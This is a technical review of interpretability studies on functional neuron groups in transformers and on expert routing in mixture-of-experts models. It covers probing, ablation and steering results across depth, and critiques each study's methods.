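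A neuron's score on a text is its highest activation on any token. Zhang and colleagues ranked the texts by this score and computed the average precision:

AP = (1/P) Σ_k precision(k)

P is the number of texts whose correct answer is "yes". The sum covers the ranks k at which those texts appear, and precision(k) is the share of "yes" texts among the top k. Suppose two of four texts are "yes" and the neuron ranks them first and third. The precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, which average to an AP of 0.83. Zhang and colleagues also reversed each neuron's ranking and kept the better result, because a neuron that activates weakly on "yes" texts is just as informative. They treat an AP of 0.5 as useless and 1 as perfect.

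### The 2023 study of T5 and Switch Transformer

Zhang and colleagues applied this to the encoders of two Google models. T5 is a dense model whose encoder reads text in both directions. Switch Transformer is similar but replaces every second MLP with an MoE layer. They divided each of T5's MLPs into 16 groups of neurons by clustering, and used Switch Transformer's 16 built-in experts as its groups.

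For each sub-function, the top neurons were the 1% in a layer with the highest AP. A group counted as functional if random placement would put that many top neurons in it less than once in 1,000 cases.

| Model | Groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained | Random | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| T5 | Random | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5 | Clustered | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
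| Switch Transformer, untrained | Random | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Switch Transformer | Random | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer | Built-in experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

The percentages are the share of groups that count as functional. The evidence for grouping is good for facts and tasks but modest for word senses, where even random groups often pass the test. The test treats sub-functions as independent, but in a trained model the same neurons are often good at many of them, so a random group that contains a few such neurons can pass.

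Clustering alone is also likely to produce some functional grouping, since neurons with similar input weights respond to similar texts and should have similar AP scores. Clustering an untrained model the same way would show how large this effect is, but Zhang and colleagues divided their untrained models only into random groups. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) clusters both trained and untrained copies of Mistral, a decoder-only model. This objection applies less to the Switch Transformer results because that model's groups existed before training.

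To test whether T5 depends on the groups, Zhang and colleagues divided its MLPs more finely, into 96 groups per layer. They then added random noise to the activations in the groups that best predicted the answers on four tasks. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in the last four layers, or about 3% of all groups in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to near chance. Accuracy fell less when they added noise to the same number of individually chosen neurons. Zhang and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that neurons in a group work together.

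The study didn't test the effect of adding noise to randomly chosen groups, so disturbing any whole groups might do similar damage. The result also doesn't show that the groups serve a specific function. Accuracy fell on five tasks that weren't used to choose the groups, and the study doesn't report whether other functions, such as recognizing facts, still worked. The noise may simply damage the model's general processing of text.

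### Partial support for growth with depth

The best neurons for tasks had higher AP scores in later layers, while the best neurons for word senses and facts scored about the same in early and late layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tasks are harder and so are better suited to the later layers.

This result only partly supports the idea that modularity grows with depth. It holds for the function with the fewest sub-functions, and it concerns the best individual neurons, not how well they form groups. A late neuron may score higher simply because its input already contains the results of earlier processing.

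What the groups have in common may also change with depth. In the lowest MoE layer of Switch Transformer, words with similar meanings tended to share experts (a rank correlation of about 0.6), but the correlation was close to zero in the higher layers.

### When the groups form during training

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000 steps. For each sub-function, they ranked the groups by the average AP of their neurons and compared the rankings in successive copies. The rank correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for groups and about 75% for individual neurons. They conclude that a coarse modular structure forms first and the functions of individual neurons stabilize later.

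An average over many neurons is less noisy than a single neuron, so group rankings would settle sooner even if the groups were arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues checked this with random groups, whose rankings settled more slowly than those of the real groups. The timeline is therefore fairly convincing, but T5's groups came from the weights at the end of training, and early checkpoints might have divided differently if clustered on their own weights. The curves also average over all layers, so they don't show whether groups in late layers form later.

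### Composition in early or late layers

The direction in which a model reads may affect where specialization appears. In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Liu (2025) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar whose rules expand one symbol into several, level by level. Some were causal models, which saw only earlier tokens, as GPT-2 does, and others were masked models, which saw tokens on both sides, as T5's encoder does. Liu scored each layer by how much its attention patterns varied with the tokens' places in the grammar's tree.

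When the models had to apply known rules to sequences with different statistics, the highest score was 0.51 in both types of model, in layer 0 of the causal models and layer 5, the last layer, of the masked models. When they had to combine known rules in new ways, the masked models again scored highest in layer 5, but the causal models scored highest in layer 1 (0.49, compared with 0.24 in layer 0). Composition was therefore concentrated in early layers in causal models and in late layers in masked models.

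Liu suggests that a causal model has to extract structure as it reads from left to right, while a masked model can first gather information from the whole sequence. If this carries over to larger models, the rise in task neurons through T5's encoder may not appear in decoder-only models. But Liu scored attention, not groups of neurons, and didn't remove any layers to test whether they were necessary.

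Liu also tracked specialization during training. The average score rose sharply in the first 5,000 steps, while the models were memorizing sequences, and then stayed level until about step 15,000. After that, as the models began to handle new combinations, the score fell slightly in causal models and stayed stable in masked ones. Liu attributes the fall to composition becoming concentrated in layer 0.

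### Tests in decoder-only models

More recent studies find groups of neurons with distinct functions in decoder-only models, but at different depths for different functions. The largest is by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, who tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table" (are) and "The key on the table" (is), and gave each MLP neuron a score:

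score = (z − z′) × ∂M/∂z

Here z and z′ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and M measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the other one. A neuron scores highly if its activation differs between the prompts and M is sensitive to that activation.

Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average Jaccard similarity was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, two tasks share roughly 23% of their top neurons within a domain and 6% across domains, so even related tasks rely mostly on different neurons.

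Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a different task, replaced their activations with values from the other prompt in each pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 when they were in different domains. The T5 experiment lacks this evidence of selective damage. The drops are this large partly because the replacement values give the model misleading information. When Han and colleagues instead used average activations in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points within a domain and by less than 1 point across domains.

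The top neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, but the language neurons were also common in early layers. The method is biased toward late layers because it scores neurons only at the last token before the answer. Early layers may do much of their processing at the words where the relevant information appears.

In GPT-2 Small, the same analysis separated language from the other domains but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the groups depend on the model being able to do the tasks, since GPT-2 Small scored below chance on reasoning. Balogh's routing neurons come from this same model, which shows little sign of this kind of modularity.

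*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found sharp groups of neurons for languages but not for academic subjects. The researchers measured each neuron's average activation in four domains and looked for neurons with more than 60% of their total in one domain, compared with 25% for an even split. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, 0.65 to 1.14% of neurons passed this test for English, Spanish, Chinese or code. None of the 939,008 neurons passed it for subjects such as biomedicine, although a linear probe could identify the subject with over 85% accuracy.

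Zeroing the 2% of neurons most selective for Chinese in Mistral-7B raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 more than zeroing random neurons did. On English text, the difference was 0.013. Armstrong and colleagues argue that groups of neurons with a shared function form only where parts of the training data use different tokens, as different languages do.

They go too far in describing the damage for subjects as flat. Zeroing a subject's most selective neurons reduced accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points more than random zeroing did, compared with 3 to 8 points on other subjects. Differences in method may also explain part of the contrast with Han and colleagues. A neuron can be equally active in biology and history questions but affect the answer only in biology, and a measure based on average activation would miss it.

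The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, while the English and code neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers. A late position makes sense for neurons that help the model choose words in a particular language. The even spread of the code neurons suggests that a sharply defined functional group doesn't have to be in the final layers.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted neurons and texts into matching groups without choosing the functions in advance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the group for information retrieval was mainly in lower layers, and the one for mathematics and code reached deeper. But their method assigns every neuron to a group, so it would produce groups even if the model had no real modules, and they didn't test the effect of disabling the groups.

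Groups of neurons may also be the wrong unit to study. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tried to separate grammar from meaning in the vectors that language models produce for sentences. Dividing the vectors' coordinates into two sets worked poorly, but rotating the vectors first worked much better. The separation held through the full depth of the network, which counts against a general increase with depth. For language models, they tested only whether each part of the vector could be used to retrieve similar sentences, not whether the model relies on that part.

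Redundancy can also keep ablation from revealing a group. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) trained two small models with the same design, but trained one to predict the next token from every intermediate layer as well. Removing selected attention heads lowered the probability of correct capitalization by 11.4% in the model with this extra training and by 2.1% in the other, though the test had only eight cases. With the extra training, 26% of predictions settled in the first two layers, compared with 5% without it. Where specialized processing appears may therefore depend on the training objective as well as the function.

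### Why a functional group is not yet a router

A group of neurons can serve a function without turning on for some inputs and off for others. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.1 on every positive review and 2.0 on every negative one. Its average precision for sentiment is 1, the maximum, but it never turns off and contributes almost the same amount on every review. By contrast, Balogh's consensus neurons clearly turn on and off, but their function is uncertain.

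Routing would mean that a few groups account for most of the computation for each token, that different tokens use different groups, and that changing which groups are active changes the result. Ablating a group shows that the model's output depends on it, but doesn't establish that the model routes particular tokens to it.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing selection in Switch Transformer by restricting the router's choices in the last four layers. After a little training on each task, the model averaged 74.5% on seven tasks when it could use only the functional experts, and 72.8% when it could use only an equal number of other experts. The functional experts did better on all seven tasks, but the small gap suggests that the other experts could largely replace them after training.

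Researchers could run a similar test in a dense model by keeping only the few groups with the largest outputs for each token, then repeating the run with the groups chosen for a different token. If the groups act as processing paths, the token's own groups should preserve the prediction much better than the other token's groups, and this difference should be larger than the one found with random groups of the same size. Running the test one layer at a time would show whether this selection becomes sharper with depth.

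## What the routers of mixture-of-experts models read at each depth

Researchers can observe every choice an MoE model's routers make, so they can check directly whether routing becomes more readable with depth. "Readable" could mean that a person can describe the information behind a router's choice, the tokens an expert receives, or what the expert adds to the residual stream, and these three change differently with depth.

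### The part of the residual stream that affects the choice

Ye and colleagues use the router's matrix R, which has one row per expert, to split the token's vector h into two perpendicular parts. The router-visible part lies in the row space of R, which means it is a sum of multiples of R's rows. The router-blind part is the remainder. To separate them, they compute the singular value decomposition R = UΣVᵀ and keep the columns of V whose singular values aren't zero:

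h_vis = V Vᵀ h

h_blind = h − h_vis

Because R h_blind is zero, the blind part can't affect the choice of expert at that layer. For example, suppose the router's rows for two experts are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If h = (3, 1, 2), the scores are 4 and 2. The visible part is (2, 2, 2), which gives the same scores, and the blind part is (1, −1, 0), which scores 0 for both experts. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 0) to h leaves the choice unchanged, although the chosen expert then receives a different input.

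The visible part can't have more dimensions than the layer has experts. That is at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 128 of 2,048 in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. In these and four other models, Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict the token's top-scoring expert from each part:

| Input to the probe | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
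| Router-visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Router-blind part | about 67% | 65–75% |

They interpret this as a hand-off, in which the experts at one layer turn blind information into the signal that the next router uses. The 99% is expected because the scores are a linear function of the visible part. The 35% is lower than the blind part's figure, but guessing among 32 to 128 equally used experts would succeed only 1 to 3% of the time, so 35% is too high to describe as "almost no information". The blind part also has 15 to 89 times as many dimensions, which gives its probe an advantage. Probes trained on random subspaces of the same size as the visible part would be a fairer comparison.

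The difference in size between the visible and blind parts also complicates their claim that the visible part "rotates" from layer to layer while the blind part accumulates. The blind parts at neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.90, and the visible parts are much less similar. But if a token's vector didn't change at all between two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the two routers used unrelated sets of 128 directions, the cosine would still be about 0.06 for the visible parts and 0.94 for the blind parts. The measurement is therefore good evidence that successive routers use different directions, but weaker evidence about how the stream itself changes.

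If successive routers sort tokens by different properties, later routers need not be easier to read. Across depths, routers tend to put their largest weights on the dimensions of h with the largest values (the average correlation is about 0.6). A probe that used only the largest 2% of dimensions predicted the top expert for 31 to 78% of tokens, depending on the model and layer, compared with 1 to 6% for a random 2%. The probe's accuracy doesn't rise steadily with depth. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 61% at layer 1, 47% at layer 9 and 61% at layer 45.

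### Token identity matters least in the middle

Ye and colleagues also tested how much each part reveals about a token's language, identity and position in the text. In all six models, the blind part held more of this information at every layer. The gap was widest in the middle layers and narrower in the first and last ones. The blind part's larger size could explain the gap, but not why it changes with depth, since the sizes stay the same.

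Results from Lasy and colleagues show a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, although they were testing something else. They predicted whether the router would choose each expert, using either the token, the token and the one before it, or features from a sparse autoencoder. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted choices that were correct) and recall (the share of actual choices predicted):

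F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Layer | Token only | Token and previous token | Autoencoder features | Variance the autoencoder misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.569 | 3.7% |
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.702 | 7.7% |
| 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.730 | 13.7% |
| 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.439 | 19.1% |
| 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.789 | 11.7% |

Token identity predicts routing best at layer 4 and worst at layer 12, the midpoint of the model. At layer 20 it predicts routing somewhat better than at layer 12. This agrees with the finding that surface features drive routing least in the middle layers.

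Routing does not become steadily more predictable with depth by either measure. The scores in the autoencoder column rise except for a drop at layer 16. The autoencoder also reconstructs the residual stream worst at that layer, so the drop may come from the autoencoder rather than the routing. A probe using the most active entries of the residual stream itself scored 0.52, 0.64, 0.59, 0.56 and 0.63 at the five layers.

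To find out where the routers' information comes from, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, traced it back to earlier components. The residual stream is a sum, so each expert's score is also a sum, apart from a normalization that all the terms share:

score of expert n = g_n · (token embedding + attention outputs + earlier MoE outputs)

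Here g_n is the router's row for expert n. A component's influence was measured by how much its contribution to the scores varies across experts. A component that adds 5 to every expert's score has zero variance and can't change which experts the router chooses, while one that adds 5 to a single expert's score may well change the choice.

In OLMoE, an open model with 16 layers and 64 experts per layer, the token embedding strongly influenced the first two routers, but its influence then fell quickly. Attention outputs influenced roughly the first four routers more than MoE outputs did, after which the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually had the most influence. If token identity becomes more important again near the top, the information probably arrives through these later components rather than directly from the embedding.

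A few early experts influenced routing many layers later. The influence of expert 9 in OLMoE's layer 1 peaked around layer 6 and again near layer 10, while that of expert 30 in layer 2 kept growing up to the last layer. Li and colleagues removed the contribution of each layer 1 expert in turn from the scores at layers 5, 10 and 15. Removing expert 9's contribution changed the ranking of the chosen experts far more than removing any other's. A distinction that can be read from a late router may therefore have formed in the first few layers.

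The variance measure makes two components with large opposite contributions both look influential, even if they cancel out. The removal test doesn't depend on variance in this way, but it covers only the experts in one layer of one model.

### Expert paths

Ye and colleagues report little clear structure in which expert a token visits at a single layer, so they followed tokens across many layers. They plotted the top expert at each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B for 500 colons. The colons marked a variable's type in code, introduced a list or statement, or separated hours from minutes. The paths formed a visibly different bundle for each use.

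The token is the same in all three cases, so its identity can't explain the difference, but the surrounding text might, since the examples came from program code, notices, schedules and server logs. A stricter test would compare two uses within the same kind of text, such as a Python colon that marks a type and one that ends an "if" line.

In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues grouped tokens from English, Chinese and Spanish text that were routed to the same top expert in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers. Tokens that share a path must have received similar scores from nine routers in a row, so we would expect the groups to be coherent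 even if each expert handled a mixture of unrelated tokens.

In a second comparison, Ye and colleagues divided the tokens at each of the nine layers into 32 clusters, using the visible part, the blind part or the whole vector. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters at all nine layers. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in each version, but the groups based on the visible part contained more varied tokens. Ten tokens sampled from a group included an average of 4.3 different ones for the visible part, 1.4 for the whole vector and 1.1 for the blind part.

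Groups from the blind part mostly repeat one word, while groups from the visible part contain different words with related functions. This is decent evidence that mid-layer routers sort by something more abstract than word form. But the two kinds of group were about equally interpretable, which doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that visible clusters are "substantially more monosemantic".

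*Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, by Antoine, Bechet and Langlais, also found linguistic information in tokens' paths, which predicted part of speech with high accuracy in six MoE models.

Neither result shows that later layers are more readable. A path becomes more specific as it includes more layers, whether those layers are early or late. Ye and colleagues chose layers 8 to 16 because surface features matter least there, and didn't compare them with the bottom or top nine layers. Forcing tokens onto other paths would show whether the paths affect the output.

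### How well a description fits one expert

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert specializes in several unrelated kinds of input, which they call superposed specialization. One reason they give is that unrelated topics rarely occur together and so can share an expert with little interference. Another is that the training penalty for using experts unevenly may spread a single topic over many experts when each batch of text is small.

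To test this, they took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted each expert's selection and grouped the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert devoted to one subject should have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters on average. The average was 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE, so experts are more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject. The method assigns each feature to only one expert, which may separate related features and make the experts look more mixed than they are. These counts cover only the deepest layer tested in each model, so they can't show a trend with depth.

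RouterInterp, which Lasy and colleagues built on this idea, describes each expert using up to 45 features. For each feature, a language model receives passages where the feature is active, including some where the router chose the expert and some where it didn't. One expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to program code, words for bruises and other injuries, the endings of brand names, and the names of electronic components.

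A second language model then used each expert's description to identify the passages containing tokens sent to that expert, which made up 15% of the passages. The descriptions scored an average F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of the expert's most frequent tokens. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26, so the descriptions capture some of the routing but miss much of it.

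The scores don't improve with depth. At layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 of gpt-oss-20b, they were 0.53, 0.51, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.45. A sparser autoencoder gave slightly different numbers, but layers 12 and 20 were again the lowest. OLMoE's scores stayed between 0.58 and 0.63.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic about single experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, they argue that an expert usually performs one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Their labels for most experts in OLMoE and two other models had F1 scores above 0.8 at every depth they tested. But half of their test passages were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. The positive passages were also ones where the expert made its largest additions to the stream. The same labelling method scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b in a harder test by Lasy and colleagues.

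Both accounts could be partly right. An expert might make its largest additions for one kind of token and smaller ones for many others. A label based on the largest additions would then describe only the expert's main task. In both studies, labels were not clearly better in later layers.

An expert's identity can be informative even when its role is hard to describe. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) studied the experts in one middle layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They reconstructed each expert's outputs from its own small set of learned features. This explained 51.8% of the variance, compared with 38.7% when they shuffled which expert used which set. Some of this advantage comes from the architecture, because each expert can write to at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions. They didn't test whether people could interpret the features.

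### Which measurements rise with depth

The best evidence for growing legibility concerns what experts write. Herbst and colleagues divided OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters and compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is zero when an expert's token distribution matches the layer's average. One score uses the tokens that the expert receives, and the other uses the tokens that its output promotes, according to the logit lens. The first score has two peaks, one in the early layers and a larger one in the middle. The second rises sharply in the late layers.

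This rise resembles the spread of prediction neurons in the later layers of dense models. Some of the rise may come from the logit lens, which works poorly in early layers. The score is highest with 5,000 clusters, the finest division Herbst and colleagues used. They also take this as strong evidence that experts perform narrow tasks, but finer divisions will tend to score higher whatever the experts do, because merging clusters can never increase the divergence.

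Several studies of how routers divide up text also find an increase:

- *An eight-layer test model.* *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) alternated ordinary and MoE layers. Specialization was low in the first MoE layer and highest in the last.
- *Large reasoning models.* *DBES* (2026) reports almost no specialization by subject in the first layers. In DeepSeek-R1, subjects then diverged up to the last layer. In Qwen3-235B-Thinking, most of them shared experts again at the end, while medical text used largely separate experts from the first layer on.
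- *Models that process images and text.* In *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), experts were more specialized in the middle and last layers than in the early ones.

Other measurements show the opposite trend. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained eight-layer models with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 tiny experts per layer. The Gini coefficient of expert use, which is 0 when all experts are used equally and close to 1 when a few are used for nearly everything, fell from 0.56 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. The average probability of the router's top choice fell from 0.29 to 0.09. In the last layer, the router's probabilities were about as spread out as an even choice among 137 experts.

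The first layer therefore makes the most selective choices, but selective choices aren't necessarily easy to interpret. Ternovtsii and Bilak also tested whether routers group frequent content words, such as "time", with equally common function words or with other content words. Grouping by grammar fitted the routing better than grouping by frequency at all eight layers, and the gap tended to widen with depth (a rank correlation of 0.81). The gap could widen because frequency matters less in later layers, even if grammar doesn't matter more. The first layer also had 77 experts devoted to grammar, and the most specialized of them received function words more than 98% of the time.

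Their most vivid example is weaker evidence. The word "bank" went to largely different experts after "muddy river" and after "The central", with an overlap of 14.3%. This compares only one pair of phrases, and if each activated four experts, the overlap is one shared expert out of seven.

A router can become more specialized while using its experts more evenly. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, the last layer had both the most even use and the highest specialization. Routing may also become more concentrated with depth but less informative about the subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes "standing committees", small groups of experts that routers favour whatever the subject. These committees often receive 20 to 40% of the routing weight in the first few layers, and 50 to 70% in the deep layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen.

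Committees and the separation that *DBES* reports could both grow with depth if the experts outside the committee became more specialized. But the studies use different models and measures, and nobody has shown that both trends occur in one model. In gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues found little separation by subject at any depth. At layers 4, 12 and 20, most experts received text from 16 sources, such as scientific papers and program code, roughly in proportion to each source's share of the total.

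### Routers that skip layers

Some routers determine whether a token goes through a layer at all. They most closely resemble the switch that Balogh looked for in GPT-2 Small, because they explicitly select either light or heavy processing.

*SkipGPT* (2025) places a router before every attention and MLP module. A linear map turns the token's vector into two scores, one for running the module and one for skipping it. The choice depends only on the difference between the scores, and therefore on a single direction in the residual stream. This should make such routers easier to interpret than those that choose among 128 experts.

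Each routing choice can also affect later layers. In the system described in *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026), a token that skips a layer leaves nothing there for later tokens to attend to. Skipping also changes the vector the token carries to later layers, which can change what their routers do. A readable pattern at one layer may therefore partly reflect earlier skips.

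Which layers get skipped depends on the task. *FiRST* (2024) added routers to the 32-layer Llama 3 8B and set them to skip 15% of the layers. For translation from English to German, the model always skipped layers 7 to 9 and layer 21. For question answering, it always skipped layer 22 on one dataset and layers 12 and 23 on another. These layers are all well away from both ends of the stack, which fits Lad and colleagues' finding that middle layers are the easiest to delete. The skipped layers otherwise show no simple trend with depth.

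The tokens that skip also change from layer to layer. *What Do Mixture-of-Depth Routers Learn?* reports that, with skipping routers trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, determiners such as "the" tended to skip the shallowest layer with a router but not the deeper ones. Fewer tokens also skipped layers where attention covers the whole text than layers where it covers only nearby tokens. Gemma 2 alternates between these two types, so this result could reflect whether a layer has an odd or even number. The pattern for determiners doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing tokens within the same layer.

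The reversal for determiners suggests that how much processing a class of words needs depends on the layer. However, these routers were added to a finished model and trained to save computation. They show which tokens a layer can most easily skip, which could be true even if the original model had no routing mechanism of its own.

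## Where changing the chosen experts changes the output

A router computes its scores from the residual stream, so they will correlate with much of what the stream contains, whether or not the choice of expert affects the model's output. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the chosen experts and observe the output.

### Readable scores with little influence

Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, asked nine MoE models to judge whether a step in a written solution was correct. Linear probes on the router scores separated correct from incorrect steps with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88 in the eight models they probed. A classifier that used only the words of the step reached 0.74.

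They then replaced the router scores in every MoE layer with scores recorded on another solution, and measured how far the model leaned towards "incorrect":

M = log p(INCORRECT) − log p(CORRECT)

Each term is an average per token of the label. The replacement shifted M in all nine models, by more than random changes of the same size did. But any disruption that makes a model less sure of its judgment will also shift M, so Du and colleagues gave the same input two sets of scores from another problem, one recorded on an incorrect step and one on a correct step:

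D = M(scores from the incorrect step) − M(scores from the correct step)

General disruption cancels out of D. Replacing the scores in all layers gave a clearly positive D in only one model, gpt-oss-20b, and replacing them in a single layer gave no model a clearly positive D. Replacing the experts' combined output in that layer gave a clearly positive D in five models, and replacing the residual stream vector did so in eight. The residual stream contains everything computed so far, so the experts' output is the fairer comparison. Information about correctness seems to reach the answer mostly through the outputs of the experts and other components, and very little through which experts run.

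Ordinary changes in routing also have a limited effect. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, ran the same questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. The example changes both the experts' weights, from g to g′, and the vector they receive, from h to h′. The change in an MoE layer's output is therefore the sum of a routing part and a content part:

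routing part = Σ_i (g′_i − g_i) E_i(h)

content part = Σ_i g′_i (E_i(h′) − E_i(h))

Adding the routing part to every MoE layer of three models changed 3.1 to 4.0% of the predicted tokens, less than half as many as the example itself changed. Random vectors of the same length produced 58 to 74% as many changes, so most of the effect came from disturbing the model in any direction. The content part had 5.6 to 80 times the effect of random vectors of its own length.

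Usage statistics are also a poor guide to an expert's influence. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested four such statistics, including how often the router picks an expert, in three MoE models. None reliably predicted how much removing an expert would raise the loss on a token, although the tests used 200 tokens each and could have missed small effects.

### Forcing tokens onto an expert path

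Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, took a more targeted approach. They forced tokens onto chosen expert paths, mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and runs 8 of 128 experts in each. To build a path for religion, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model. The target expert in each layer is the one that most often scored highest for those words. While the model generated text, they added a constant s to the target's score r:

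r′ = r + s

The other 127 scores stay the same. If the target expert wasn't already among the eight selected, it replaces the lowest-scoring one. The bias doesn't change the token vector that the layer's experts receive, so any change in the layer's output must come from which experts run and how much weight they get. Inputs to later layers do change, because they include the forced experts' output.

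The usual bias was s = 8 in layers 16 to 31. Adding 8 to an expert's score multiplies its weight relative to each of the others by e⁸, or about 3,000. For comparison, Athmaram and colleagues applied the same bias to a path made up of one randomly chosen expert per layer.

### Format changes the text, but topic barely does

The format test used the colon, which follows different paths in different roles. Athmaram and colleagues took prompts where a colon introduces a variable's type in Python and steered layers 8 to 39 onto the path of a colon in a clock time. Digits rose from 0.087 of the output to 0.792, about 9 times the unsteered share. The random path lowered the share to 0.018, so the clock-time path's share was 44 times the random path's. One steered output was "188108824081", which isn't a time, so the path may correspond more closely to writing digits than to writing a clock time.

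For topics, they built the religion path from Chinese words and used it to steer 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path can't work by repeating the words used to build it. English religion words became 7.1 times as likely as under the random path, and those on a second list became 12.4 times as likely. The effect was also larger than with any of 30 different random paths.

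The text hardly changed. The probability of a religion word rose only from about 0.12% to 0.83%. A path for money made money words 3.6 times as likely as the random path did, but they were still only about 1% of the words written.

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that format shows up in the generated text because it reinforces itself, so that once the model has written a digit, more digits become likely. They tested this by steering only some of the 12 generated tokens.

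| Tokens steered | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

If steering affected only the steered tokens, and all tokens were equally long, steering the first four could raise the share to at most 0.39. The measured share was 0.60, which is good evidence that the model writes more digits after it has already written some.

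It is weaker evidence about topics, because Athmaram and colleagues report no such test for them. The small size of the shift could explain why topics don't appear in the generated text. At a probability of 0.83% per token, a model that samples its output would write a religion word about once every 120 tokens, and one that always picks the most likely token might never write one. A direct test of the self-reinforcement account would be to start the continuation with a religion word and check whether more follow.

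### Why the middle layers matter here

Steering worked best in the middle of the model. In the format test, now with a bias of 16, steering the middle layers gave clock-time tokens a probability of 0.418, compared with 0.076 for early layers and 0.088 for late ones. For religion, Athmaram and colleagues steered one window of eight layers at a time. Steering the two middle windows made religion words 3.5 and 8.4 times as likely as under the random path, and steering the other windows had no effect.

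Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, found a similar depth pattern with a gentler intervention. They identified the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses for mathematics in English, then raised those experts' router scores by half a standard deviation while the model solved problems in ten other languages. Doing this in layers 8 to 35 (counting from 1) raised average accuracy from 76.4% to 78.0%. Two other models improved by 1.4 and 2.6 points when the intervention was applied to their own middle layers. Intervening slightly outside these ranges made performance worse. The researchers tuned the strength of the intervention and the choice of experts for each model, which may account for part of these small gains.

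They also found that the experts used for different languages are most similar in the middle layers. This may be why a path built from Chinese words affects English text only in those layers.

In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, Balogh found the clearest routing neurons in the last layer. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Balogh looked for neurons whose firing sorts tokens by how much nonlinear processing they receive, and zeroing the clearest of them barely changed perplexity. Athmaram and colleagues measured how much a forced change affects the output. Later layers can build on a change made in a middle layer, while a change in the last layer can only adjust the current prediction directly. Intervening in the layer where this sorting is clearest could therefore be a poor way to steer the output.

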